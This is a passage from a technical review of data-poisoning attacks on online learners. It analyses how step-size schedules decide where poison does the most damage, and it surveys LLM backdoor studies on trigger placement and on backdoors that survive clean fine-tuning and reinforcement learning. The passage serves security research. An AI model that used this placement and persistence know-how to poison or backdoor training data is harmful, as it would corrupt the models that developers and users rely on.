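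An attacker who maximises this loss can keep raising it while the error rate stays at 50%. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, is wrong half the time on balanced data. As it becomes more confident, the loss on its wrong answers grows without limit, while the loss on its right answers cannot fall below zero.

Wang and Chaudhuri solve this with label inversion. They flip every label in the validation set and search for the model that fits the flipped labels best. In symbols, they maximise

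L(w) = −Σ log(1 + exp(y w·x))

where y is the original label. An example that the model already gets confidently wrong now contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The examples it still gets right contribute the most.

As an example, two validation messages could be (1, 0.2) with label +1 and (1, −0.2) with label −1. They have the same first feature, so a classifier can distinguish them only by the second.

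| Model | Weights | Error | Ordinary loss | Label-inversion objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0, 10) | 0% | 0.25 | −4.25 |
| Constant | (10, 0) | 50% | 10.00 | −10.00 |
| Reversed | (0, −10) | 100% | 4.25 | −0.25 |

The ordinary loss is highest for the constant model, although the reversed model makes twice as many errors. At weights (10, 0), this loss rises fastest in the direction (1, −0.2), which raises the scores of both messages, so the model keeps giving them the same label with increasing confidence. The label-inversion objective rises fastest in the direction (−1, −0.2), which shrinks the weight responsible for the constant answer.

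The new objective is concave in the weights, so any local maximum over the weights is also a global maximum. But the attacker controls the examples, not the weights, and the mapping from examples to weights can still create local maxima that are not global.

Label inversion also ranks the constant model below the correct one in the table, even though the constant model makes more errors. An attacker whose budget is too small to reverse the classifier might do more damage by aiming for a constant one, but this objective can steer the search away from that target.

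### Changing features instead of labels

Gradient search works on quantities that can change gradually, but a label can only be +1 or −1. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore keep every label fixed and change only the features. This works because (x, y) and (−x, −y) produce the same logistic update, so moving x to −x has the same effect as flipping the label. Each feature may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the attacker can make this move in small steps.

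The attacker loses no options this way, but the search may fail to find the best one. Suppose the one-feature learner has a weight of 3 when the last example, (1, +1), arrives, and the attacker wants the lowest possible final weight. Lowering the feature from 1 to 0.9 makes the example slightly harder to classify and raises the final weight from 3.024 to 3.028. A gradient step would therefore increase the feature, which the feasible set forbids, so the search stops where it began. Moving the feature to −1 would have lowered the final weight to 2.524.

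With one feature, this trap appears whenever the score of a correctly classified example exceeds about 1.28. It is most likely when the model is confident, as a well-trained starting model often is. Biggio and colleagues start their search from a copy of a clean example with its label flipped, so the search begins past this trap. The 2018 searches start from the clean examples.

An attacker who can change features freely may also produce poisoned examples that no real input would match. Wang and Chaudhuri use a random projection to compress each digit image to 50 numbers, and the attacker alters those numbers directly. The feasible set doesn't require the altered numbers to be the projection of an image with valid pixel values. An attacker who has to submit actual images might therefore do less damage than the experiment suggests.

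### Three ways to search for positions

An attacker who may change 40 of 400 examples has about 2 × 10⁵⁵ sets of positions to choose from. Wang and Chaudhuri propose three searches that try only a small share of them. The basic step in all three is to move an example a short distance along its gradient, then set any feature outside the allowed range to the nearest limit.

**The Incremental Attack** computes the gradient for every example in the stream, changes the example with the largest gradient, and repeats. It stops when it has changed K different examples or when further steps make no difference. The search is slow because each repetition requires a new run of the learner and a new backward pass but changes only one example.

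Choosing the example with the largest gradient can miss the most damaging change. In the three-example stream, a small change to the first example's feature moves the final weight by 0.030 times the change, compared with 0.016 for the second and 0.002 for the third. With a budget of one, the search picks the first example and ends with a weight of 0.962. Changing the third example would have brought the weight down to 0.867, but most of that effect appears only when the change is large.

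The published pseudocode also fails to exclude examples that have already reached the edge of the feasible set. If such an example still has the largest gradient, the search keeps selecting it and makes no further changes. This happens in the three-example stream with a budget of two. The first feature reaches −1, and the search never changes the others.

**The Interval Attack** changes K consecutive examples. For each possible starting point, it adjusts all K examples together over many steps and records the damage, then keeps the most damaging block. Because it tries every part of the stream, a misleading initial gradient cannot lock it into the wrong position. But it cannot spread the changed examples across the stream. The effect is strongest on the models produced soon after the block, which is a disadvantage when damage to every model counts.

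The Interval Attack, which Wang and Chaudhuri describe as faster than the Incremental Attack, is faster only with some settings. If each example needs M steps, then for K = 40 and T = 400 the Incremental Attack needs at least 40 × M passes over the stream, while the Interval Attack needs 360 × M to try all 360 starting points. The pseudocode lets the attacker skip starting points, and trying every tenth one reduces the total to 36 × M.

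**The Teach-and-Reinforce Attack** uses a fixed pattern. The attacker changes the first αK examples to teach the learner a bad model, then spaces the other changes evenly over the rest of the stream to keep it there. The gap between the later changes is

s = ⌈(T − αK) / ((1 − α)K)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With T = 400, K = 40 and α = 0.5, the attacker changes the first 20 examples and then every 19th one. Wang and Chaudhuri try α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keep the best. At α = 0 the changes are evenly spaced from the start.

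This search takes little computation because it compares only four patterns, but it can never concentrate the poison in the middle or at the end of the stream, even if that would do more damage to the final model.

| Search | Positions it can choose | Passes for T = 400, K = 40 | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Any | At least 40M | Commits to a poor position or gets stuck |
| Interval | One block of K examples | 360M, or 36M if it tries every tenth start | Effect fades outside the block |
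| Teach-and-Reinforce | Four fixed patterns | 4M | Cannot concentrate on a late position |

### The 2018 experiment

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the searches on four data sets: two-dimensional points from two overlapping clouds, handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, sandals and boots from Fashion-MNIST, and emails from Spambase. On each data set, they tried both objectives with all three step-size schedules, for a total of 24 combinations. Every stream had 400 examples, and λ was always 0.4. Each result is the average test accuracy over eight runs.

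They compared the searches with two simpler attacks:

- The offline attack generates K poison points with the method of Biggio and colleagues and puts them at random positions in the stream.
- The label-flip attack flips K labels at the start of the stream, at the end or at random positions. The plots show whichever of the three placements did best.

The Incremental and Interval attacks were the strongest overall when only the final model counted, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the strongest when every model counted. The best online attack outperformed both simpler attacks. The three searches did a lot of damage on every data set except the two-dimensional one. They were more effective under fast decay than under the other schedules, and the positions they chose changed with the schedule and the objective.

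The failure in two dimensions may come from the limit on feature values. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, a poison point can have length at most √2 in two dimensions and √50, or about 7.1, in the compressed image data. At the same step size, a poison point can therefore push the image classifier five times as far as the two-dimensional one. Wang and Chaudhuri did not test this explanation.

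The comparison with label flipping is persuasive because it reports the best of three placements for label flipping, which favours the simpler attack. Label flipping may be weaker because the attacker can't change the clean example's features x, and a flipped label shifts the next weights by ηx. A gradient search can choose features that shift the weights further and in a direction more useful to the attacker.

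The comparison with the offline attack is harder to interpret because that attack differs from the online ones in both how it designs the poisoned points and where it places them in the stream. It designs them for a learner that adds them to a fixed training set and minimises the loss. Wang and Chaudhuri conclude that an attacker gains by exploiting the online nature of the problem, but the gap in performance does not show how much the attacker gains from better timing alone. Placing the offline points at the positions that the online searches chose would help to separate the effect of timing from that of design.

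The size of the damage is also uncertain. The paper plots accuracy as curves, and its text gives only one accuracy value, more than 90% on clean streams. The paper is therefore better evidence for how the attacks rank than for how many poison points an attacker needs to reach a given error rate.

A later experiment by Wang and colleagues supports part of the ranking. Instead of searching for positions, they inserted all the poison at the end of the stream and optimised the K points together. On breast cancer records, film reviews and two sets of images, this was typically the strongest of the four attacks they tried on the final model. An attack designed for offline learners was ineffective. The two studies share two authors, and both used the MNIST 1s and 7s and pictures from Fashion-MNIST. The breast cancer and film review data were new, and the later study measured success by how closely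 the final model matched a reversed target.

The fully-online result has less support. Wang and colleagues did not reuse the earlier fully-online searches because they considered that existing methods either needed too much computation for long streams with many features or required knowing the whole stream. They reran a semi-online attack each time the attacker could insert an example. The evidence for Teach-and-Reinforce's advantage therefore comes from the 2018 streams of 400 examples.

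## How the step-size schedule decides which examples do most damage

The 2018 searches chose different positions under different step-size schedules, and the update rule explains most of this pattern. When the steps shrink over time, early points get larger steps, but their effects have to last through more updates.

### The influence of a position

Number the examples from 1 to T here, because a 1/t schedule has no value at t = 0. Suppose the attacker changes the gradient at step i by a fixed amount. The next model moves by ηᵢ times that amount. Each later update then multiplies the displacement by the matrix Jₛ from the backward recurrence, which shrinks it more in some directions than in others. Replacing that matrix with a single number, 1 − ηₛh, gives a linear approximation for the influence of position i on the final model:

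Aᵢ = ηᵢ(1 − ηᵢ₊₁h)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂h) … (1 − η_T h)

The curvature h is the rate, per unit of step size, at which later updates erase the displacement. For a displacement in direction u (a vector of length one), a later example s gives

h = λ + pₛ(1 − pₛ)(xₛ·u)²

where pₛ is again the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. With λ = 0.4 and 50 features between −1 and 1, as in the 2018 digit experiment, a single example can have a curvature anywhere from 0.4 to 12.9.

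With a constant step size of 0.005 and h = 2, each update erases 1% of the remaining displacement. Half of the original displacement is left after 69 updates, and 1.8% after 399.

This approximation follows from the update rule. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) derive nearly the same product outside the study of poisoning, for gradient descent on a quadratic loss, in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. Their version has an extra factor of h because they track how strongly each batch pulls the model towards that batch's own best weights, whereas Aᵢ tracks a fixed change to the gradient.

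### Comparing early and late positions

Position i + 1 has more influence than position i when ηᵢ₊₁ is greater than ηᵢ(1 − ηᵢ₊₁h). Rearranging gives

ηᵢh > (ηᵢ − ηᵢ₊₁) / ηᵢ₊₁

The right-hand side is the relative fall in the step size, so a later point does more damage when the learner forgets faster than its step size shrinks. Dividing both sides by ηᵢ puts this condition in a form that is easier to apply: 1/ηᵢ₊₁ − 1/ηᵢ < h.

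- **Constant steps.** The difference is zero, so influence always rises towards the end of the stream.
- **Steps of c/t.** The difference is always 1/c. Early points have more influence if ch is below 1, and late points if ch is above 1. If ch is exactly 1, every position has the same influence, c/T.
- **Steps of c/√t.** The difference is about 1/(2c√t), which shrinks as the stream goes on. Influence falls until about step 1/(4c²h²) and rises after that, so the most influential position is either the first or the last.

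In the 2018 digit experiment, c was 0.25 for fast decay (1/t) and 0.1 for slow decay (1/√t). With h = 2, these step sizes give the following influences on the final model.

| Schedule | Example 1 | Example 100 | Example 200 | Example 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00009 | 0.00025 | 0.00067 | 0.005 |
| Slow decay | 0.00005 | 0.00018 | 0.00067 | 0.005 |
| Fast decay | 0.0141 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

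With slow decay, the first step is 20 times the size of the last, but the first example has only about a hundredth of the last example's influence, because the large early steps on the clean examples that follow erase most of its effect.

### When every model counts

Under the fully-online objective, a change at step i counts through the model produced by that step and every later one, so its summed influence is

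Fᵢ = ηᵢ[1 + (1 − ηᵢ₊₁h) + (1 − ηᵢ₊₁h)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂h) + …]

The sum has one term for each model from step i to step T. An early point gets more terms, which changes the answer even for constant steps. In that case the sum is

Fᵢ = (1 − (1 − ηh)^(T−i+1)) / h

This falls as i grows, so the first position is always the best one. The same is true of both decaying schedules for any fixed h, provided that no step is large enough to overshoot (ηh stays below 1). With h = 2, the summed influences are:

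| Schedule | Example 1 | Example 100 | Example 200 | Example 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.005 |
| Slow decay | 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Fast decay | 10.8 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.0006 |

Under constant steps, an attacker loses little by waiting. Example 200 has 88% of the summed influence of example 1, because the displacement from either example fades within a few hundred steps and does nearly all its damage before the stream ends. At h = 0.4 the figure drops to 60%, because the displacement from example 200 would have lasted beyond the end of the stream.

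### The positions that the 2018 attacks chose

Wang and Chaudhuri recorded where their three searches placed the poison. They labelled the Incremental and Interval attacks by whether the positions were mostly at the start, mostly at the end or spread evenly across the stream. For Teach-and-Reinforce they reported α, the share of the budget used at the start.

| Schedule | Objective | Incremental | Interval | Teach-and-Reinforce (α) |
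|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decay | Final model | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| Constant | Final model | End | End | 0 |
| Slow decay | Final model | End | End | 0 |
| Fast decay | All models | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| Constant | All models | Start or spread out | Start | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| Slow decay | All models | Start or spread out | Start | 0 or 0.75 |

A cell has two entries where the results differed between data sets. On the digits and the clothing images, the Incremental Attack spread its points out, and Teach-and-Reinforce used the smaller α. On the two-dimensional points and the emails, both attacks put most of the poison at the start.

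The influence formula reproduces much of this table without any assumption about h. It implies that poison does more damage at the end of the stream under constant steps when only the final model counts, and at the start under all three schedules when every model counts. Teach-and-Reinforce cannot concentrate its poison at the end, so its closest option is α = 0, which spreads the points evenly.

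For the two decaying schedules with the final-model objective, whether early or late examples have more influence depends on the curvature h. Under fast decay, early examples have more influence in the digit experiment only if h is below 1/0.25 = 4. Under slow decay, the last example has more influence than the first if h is above about 0.79. A curvature between roughly 0.8 and 4 therefore accounts for both rows.

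The lower limit is looser for an attacker who changes a block of examples. Under slow decay, influence drops steeply after the first few steps, so the last 40 examples together have more influence than the first 40 when h exceeds about 0.54. For the emails, the fast-decay constant was 0.5, which lowers the upper limit to 2.

The two-dimensional data leave less room for choosing a convenient h. Each point has two features between −1 and 1, so its squared length is at most 2, and the curvature h must lie between 0.4, which comes from the regulariser, and 0.9. In that range, an attack under fast decay must do more damage at the start, as the searches found. For slow decay, Wang and Chaudhuri recorded the Interval Attack's positions at a budget of 160. A block that long does more damage at the end if h is above about 0.46, so the data need to add only about 0.06 to the regulariser's curvature.

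This agreement is encouraging but not a strong test, because nobody measured h and a wide range of values fits the digit results. A single value of h also ignores large differences between directions. Suppose half of a displacement lies in a direction with h = 4 and half in one with h = 0.4. After 400 constant steps of 0.005, about 22% of the total is left, nearly all of it in the second direction. Using the average curvature of 2.2 would give 1.2%. Early poison can therefore last much longer than the average suggests, and an attacker who controls the features can target the directions that clean data rarely correct.

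The assumption of a fixed change to the gradient also fails in practice. A poison point has the largest effect when the model strongly predicts a different label. As the poison shifts the model's predictions toward that point's label, further copies have less effect, which is a reason to spread the points out. Another reason is that errors cannot increase once the model misclassifies every example. The sum Fᵢ leaves out both effects.

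The extra factor of 2 in the published gradient formula may also have mattered. A search using it would have computed a curvature of at least 0.8 from the regulariser alone, enough to make the last example look better than the first under slow decay. This could have affected the Incremental Attack, which ranks examples by their gradients. The Interval Attack is less exposed to the error because it compares finished blocks by the damage they do to the actual learner.

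### Whether 1/t schedules are more vulnerable

Wang and Chaudhuri conjectured that their attacks did more damage under fast decay because the step size drops so quickly that the first few examples largely decide the model. They offered a similar explanation for why the final model was easier to attack than the whole sequence, and suggested averaging recent models as a remedy, but did not test either idea.

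If P(i) is the share of a displacement after step i that survives to the end, then by the influence formula, the influences of examples a through b sum to (P(b) − P(a − 1))/h. The total for the whole stream is therefore less than 1/h under any schedule, though the schedule can move influence between positions.

The next table gives the total for the most influential block of 40 consecutive examples, using the step sizes from the digit experiment.

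| Curvature h | Constant | Slow decay | Fast decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.025 |

The formula supports the conjecture well at h = 1. The first 40 examples carry 47% of the stream's total influence under fast decay, while the last 40 carry 21% under constant steps and 19% under slow decay. At h = 2 the corresponding shares are 30%, 34% and 34%, so fast decay is slightly the safest. The ranking reverses at about h = 1.8. If h was between about 0.54 and 1.8 in the digit experiment, the formula would explain both the positions the searches found and the greater damage under fast decay.

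The conjecture is therefore plausible for the 2018 settings, but it doesn't extend to every 1/t schedule. The usual theoretical choice for a regularised loss is η = 1/(λt), so c = 1/λ. Since h is at least λ, ch is at least 1, and poisoning early positions has no advantage. Wang and Chaudhuri multiplied this step size by 0.1 or 0.2, which allowed ch to fall below 1. The default schedule in scikit-learn is 1/(α(t + t₀)), where α is the regularisation strength. It also has c = 1/α, so with L2 regularisation it should not favour early poison either.

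Adding t₀ also helps when ch is below 1, because it removes the very large first steps. Early points still have more influence than later ones, since successive values of 1/η still differ by 1/c. With c = 0.25 and h = 1, the first of 400 examples has 97 times the influence of the last. Setting t₀ to 100 reduces this to 3.3 times. An experiment that varied c and t₀ separately would show whether the vulnerability comes from the 1/t shape or from the constants.

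### Learning-rate schedules in large networks

Large language models are trained on a long stream of text, usually with a single pass over most of it, so the timing of poisoned examples could matter for them too. Their developers generally call the step size the learning rate. Many use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient and shrinks all the weights slightly at every step (weight decay).

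Bergsma and colleagues show that under AdamW the same product describes how much each update contributes to the final weights, with the weight-decay strength in place of the curvature. To test whether position matters for useful data, they trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens (pieces of words), inserting 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text into a different tenth of the run each time. In one schedule, where the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the code-heavy text helped most just before the drop, although the ordinary training loss was lowest at the end.

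A learning rate that decays linearly to zero also moves the best position away from the very end. For steps of η₀(1 − t/T), 1/η grows ever faster as the rate nears zero, so the condition for a later point to have more influence eventually fails. Influence peaks about √(T/(η₀h)) steps before the end. With T = 10,000 and η₀h = 0.01, the peak comes 1,000 steps before the end. Bergsma and colleagues similarly found that models trained with a linear decay to zero retained the last batches less well than slightly earlier ones.

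The product alone was inaccurate early in training. In a network that starts from random weights, the best weights for a given batch change as the rest of the network develops, so an early update can stay in the weights but stop being useful. Bergsma and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the product by a power of the fraction of training completed. The corrected curves had a correlation of about 98% with the measured ones. A model that started from a trained checkpoint needed almost no correction, and this setup is closer to that of a streaming classifier that starts from trained weights.

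*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares schedules directly. The researchers started with a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on 21 billion more tokens, between 10% and 48% of which were mathematical text. With a constant learning rate, the model had the lowest loss on mathematics when all the mathematical text came at the end. With a rate that decayed throughout, it did better when the mathematical text was introduced earlier and mixed with web text. This reversal appeared at every share of mathematics they tried and in a larger model of a different design.

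They also proved a version of this for a quadratic loss. Placing all the special data (here, mathematics) at the end is optimal under a constant rate, but not if the rate falls linearly by more than about 37% over the run and the special data make up a small enough share. The reason differs in part from the one for linear classifiers. Web text in their model never erases what the network learned from mathematics, so under a constant rate every order gives the same average progress on mathematics. Late placement is still better because the mathematical examples then remove more of the random error that accumulated earlier.

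Both studies tested the placement of data that the developers wanted the model to learn from. Their results make it likely that the schedule matters to an attacker too, but poison competes with clean data in a way that useful text may not.

Individual examples also differ in when they matter. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) describes removing each of 256 training examples for one epoch at a time and retraining the network. Some examples mattered early in training, some mattered late, and the influence of others fluctuated. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), briefly leaving out one item in a toy network did the most harm to the learning of a related item around step 3,000. A formula based only on the schedule cannot capture this, because an example's gradient depends on what the network has already learned.

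### Poison placed first, last or throughout

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the position of the poison itself in the training data. They planted backdoors, so they measured how often a trigger phrase produced the attacker's behaviour rather than how far overall accuracy fell. In the main timing experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They put the poisoned examples at the start, at the end or at random positions in a training set of 1,000 or 10,000 examples.

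| Placement | Constant learning rate | Linearly falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| End | Effective with about 100 or more poisoned examples | Ineffective |
| Random | Most effective | Most effective |

Late poison failed under a falling rate, as the influence formula predicts, and Souly and colleagues attribute this to the small steps at the end. Early poison failed because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of the amount of poison. Since poison was weak at both ends, the formula would put the most influential positions somewhere in between. Random placement covers that region, but the experiment did not include a block of poison in the middle, so it cannot show where the peak lies.

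One result goes against the formula. With a constant learning rate and only the order changed, 20 poisoned examples left a partial backdoor when they came before the clean fine-tuning but not when they came after it. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation but suggested that clean fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn. In terms of the formula, the poison's gradient differed between the two positions. An attacker with few poisoned examples may therefore have to act before the model settles, even if later updates weaken the effect.

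The number of poison points needed also depends on the step size. In tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo with 1,000 examples in total, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a factor of only 4.5. A smaller learning rate weakens each poison point, but clean examples also undo the damage more slowly.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns a backdoor, separately from how well it keeps it. They took checkpoints of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run, and trained each at the same low learning rate on batches made up entirely of poison. All three learned to switch from English to German at the trigger after about four batches. The amount of earlier clean training made no clear difference to this speed, so any advantage of late poison in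 this setting must come from what happens after the model learns the backdoor.

### How long early poison lasts

When Souly and colleagues continued clean training after poisoning the last Pythia checkpoint, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a constant learning rate and a single curvature, the displacement would shrink exponentially. The slower decline would fit a backdoor that lies partly in parameter directions that training on ordinary text barely changes, though the success rate doesn't directly measure displacement. In a related test, three mixtures of poison all produced nearly perfect backdoors that faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, which no single rate of forgetting can produce.

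In a linear classifier, this can happen when the trigger is a feature that is zero in every clean example. The term pₛ(1 − pₛ)(xₛ·u)² is then zero for the trigger's weight, so only the regulariser reduces the poison's effect. With no regulariser, h is zero and a position's influence equals its step size, so the attacker should poison the stream when the steps are largest, whatever happens later.

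Later data that contradict the backdoor weaken it, and the content of these examples can matter more than their number. Souly and colleagues gave poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo models 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers, which sharply weakened the language-switching backdoor without removing it. In Pythia, 250 training steps on such examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

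Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) explain slow forgetting mathematically in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They measure how much poison worsens a language model's predictions on clean text, not whether a backdoor works. Near a late checkpoint, they split the effect of poison into an offset from poison seen before the checkpoint and a response to poison seen after it. The offset shrinks exponentially in each direction, as in the influence formula, but if many directions have very low curvature, the total offset shrinks only as a power of the training time since the checkpoint. Meanwhile, the response to new poison grows.

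Halder and colleagues call the link to language models a modelling hypothesis, and several of its assumptions are untested. Their training runs kept the share of poison fixed and did not vary when a set amount of poison arrived. The runs do show that the effect of a given share changes during training, so a measurement at one checkpoint may not hold at another.

Experiments on complete training pipelines give mixed results. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests poison that makes a model prefer one named entity to another without any trigger. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this preference by 18.6 percentage points in a 65-million-parameter model. Clean instruction fine-tuning after this early poisoning reduced the effect to 7.4 points, about 40% of its original size. In the larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than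 15% of the effect remained.

Backdoors can survive later clean training much better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data in the first stage of training, then ran three clean stages: fine-tuning on instructions, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. Poison that described the target behaviour left working backdoors in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, with both triggers tested. Examples that demonstrated the behaviour left a much weaker backdoor.

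The success rate in that study was low right after the poisoned stage and rose during the first clean stage. The researchers tested the model in a chat format that it learned only during clean fine-tuning, and the backdoor could not work well until then. In the influence formula, later updates can only shrink a displacement, so the formula cannot describe poison that has little effect until clean training enables it. Testing a neural network soon after the poison arrives can therefore miss damage that appears later.

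## Attacking without knowing the rest of the stream

Wang and Chaudhuri's three searches rerun the learner over the complete stream, so the attacker needs every later example before making the first change. A spammer, for example, can't see future mail. Later work drops the assumption that the attacker knows the whole stream and measures how much less damage the attacker does without that knowledge.

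### What clairvoyance assumes

The main objection to a clairvoyant attacker is that planning every change in advance makes an online attack an offline one. Wang and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the semi-online attacker's knowledge of the stream resembles an offline learner's.

Wang and Chaudhuri defend the assumption by arguing that earlier work made it too, that security by obscurity is bad practice, and that attackers can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters. These are good reasons to assume that the attacker knows the model and its settings, but weaker reasons to assume that the attacker knows future examples, which even the operator doesn't know and reverse-engineering can't reveal.

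A stronger reply is that worst-case analysis doesn't require a realistic attacker, because an attacker with the same powers but less information can do no more damage than the best clairvoyant attack.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels (2025)* removes the need for future examples by giving the attacker a separate goal for each round. The paper notes that the best sequence of label flips depends on the whole future course of training. Its attacker instead chooses flips that work against the current clean gradient or push the current model towards a target. This attack is greedy, and two earlier studies disagree about how much effectiveness a greedy attack loses.

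### Planning on a sampled future

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues, who knows the learner but not the future examples, may alter each example as it arrives but not afterwards. The attacker wants a low total cost, which adds the model's distance from a target to the size of each alteration. The main method repeats four steps:

1. Draw a plausible future at random from the examples seen so far.
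2. Find the series of changes that gives the lowest total cost over that future, up to a fixed number of steps ahead (the horizon).
3. Make only the first change.
4. Observe the next real example and plan again.

Engineers call this model predictive control. The second method uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a rule that maps the current model and example to a change. The researchers trained it before the attack and never updated it.

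The simplest test used online clustering, in which the learner tracks the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. The step size was 0.01 and the stream had 500 examples.

| Attack | Total cost | Share of the clairvoyant attack's saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3,372 | 11% |
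| Planning ahead | 1,265 | 99.6% |
| Learned policy | 1,267 | 99.5% |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 | 100% |

The greedy attacker changed each example only slightly and never got the centres near the target. The planner made large changes at first, then smaller ones to hold the centres in place.

The pattern was similar on ten real data sets, five for logistic regression and five for clustering, with streams of 300 examples. The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven data sets where it planned 80 steps ahead. On the other three, the researchers cut the horizon to 20 steps to keep the planner's running time within the 24 hours that training the policy took, and the learned policy did better than the planner. On all ten data sets, the greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack.

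An attacker with 24 hours to make 300 changes can spend almost five minutes on each. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that the attacker use planning if the learner updates about once a day, and a learned policy if it updates more often.

These results are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the rest of the stream when it resembles earlier data. In the experiments the resemblance was very close, because the researchers drew each stream at random, with replacement, from a finite data set and gave the attacker 1,000 earlier draws from the same set. One of the sets, Sonar, has 208 examples, so the attacker would have seen about 99% of them, though not the order in which they would appear in the stream.

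Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by estimating the data distribution. If the estimate differs from the truth by ε (the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the extra cost is at most

γ C_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where C_max is the largest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount per step. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, no attack can cost more than 100 C_max in total, so the formula says nothing unless ε is below about 0.01. Even for a fair coin, an estimate from 1,000 tosses typically has an ε of about 0.025. The theorem shows that the loss shrinks as the attacker collects data, but the near-clairvoyant performance is an experimental finding.

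### A labeller, a learner and an attacker

Margiotta and colleagues study a simpler attack that allows exact results. A clean model labels each input, and the learner trains on the labelled examples in batches. The attacker has a target model and can move the labels in each batch part of the way towards the target's labels. If y is the clean label and y′ is the target's, the learner receives

(1 − a)y + ay′

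The attack strength a is 0 for no attack and 1 for a complete switch to the target's labels. In the basic model, one value of a applies to the whole batch. The attacker's objective penalizes the distance between the learner and the target, and adds a penalty of C times a² for altering the labels.

The result for linear learners follows from the update rule. Suppose the learner minimises squared error, the batches are very large, and the inputs vary equally in every direction with a variance of one. Let r be how far the learner has moved from the clean model (r = 0) to the target (r = 1). Each update then changes r to

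r + η(a − r)

With a constant attack strength, r settles where the change is zero, at r = a. If the squared distance between the clean model and the target counts as 1, the long-run cost per step is

Ca² + (1 − a)²

The minimum is at a = 1/(1 + C), which gives the fraction quoted earlier for the learner's final position. When altering labels carries no penalty (C = 0), the learner ends up at the target, and at C = 3 it moves a quarter of the way. The step size doesn't appear in the formula because it affects only how fast the learner reaches its final position.

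### Why accuracy collapses at a critical strength

The learner's weights change smoothly as the attack gets stronger, but its predictions depend only on the sign of the score. If the target is the exact reverse of the clean model, the final weights are (1 − 2r) times the clean weights. They point the same way as the clean weights when r is below one half, are zero at one half, and point the opposite way above it. With the best constant attack, the reversal happens at C = 1, which explains the jump in accuracy described earlier.

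The target affects how sudden the collapse is. The next table gives the final model's accuracy for targets at three angles to the clean model, when the target and the clean model have weights of the same length.

| Cost C | Exact reverse (180°) | Nearly reversed (170°) | Unrelated (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | No prediction | 53% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 36% | 73% |
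| 0.5 | 0% | 11% | 65% |

At 170° the fall is steep but continuous, because the weights rotate from one direction to the other without passing through zero. At 90° there is no sign of a threshold. Strong attacks therefore don't always cause a sharp drop, so a gradual decline isn't evidence that nobody is attacking.

The critical strength is also high, so causing the collapse takes a great deal of control over the stream. In a large batch, reversing a random share a of the labels has the same average effect as moving every label a fraction a of the way to its opposite. To reach the threshold against an exact reverse, the attacker must therefore reverse half the labels, at which point the clean and poisoned examples cancel out.

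When the attack strength varies from batch to batch, smaller batches make the jump less sharp. Near the threshold the learner's weights are close to zero, so random variation between batches can determine their direction.

### Small batches and partly poisoned batches

A greedy attacker sees each batch before choosing the attack strength a. Let q be the average squared size of the batch's inputs along the line from the clean model to the target. An attack of strength a moves the learner by ηqa, but the effort it takes depends only on a. The attacker should therefore save effort for batches with a high q.

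In a large batch q is always close to 1, so there is nothing to choose between. In a batch of b examples with normally distributed inputs, q has a variance of 2/b. For very small steps, the best attack strength is proportional to q, and the learner settles at

r = (1 + 2/b) / (1 + 2/b + C)

| Batch size b | Constant attack, C = 1 | Adapted to each batch, C = 1 | Cost below which the adapted attack reverses the learner |
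|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the way | 75% | 3 |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 50% | 50.5% | 1.02 |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 1 |

With one example per batch, the adapted attack moves the average label a quarter of the way to the target's label, but the learner moves three quarters of the way.

The attacker gains by being selective, and small batches help because the attacker must use one strength for the whole batch. An attacker who could set each label separately would reach 75% at any batch size, so larger batches defend only against attackers who can't.

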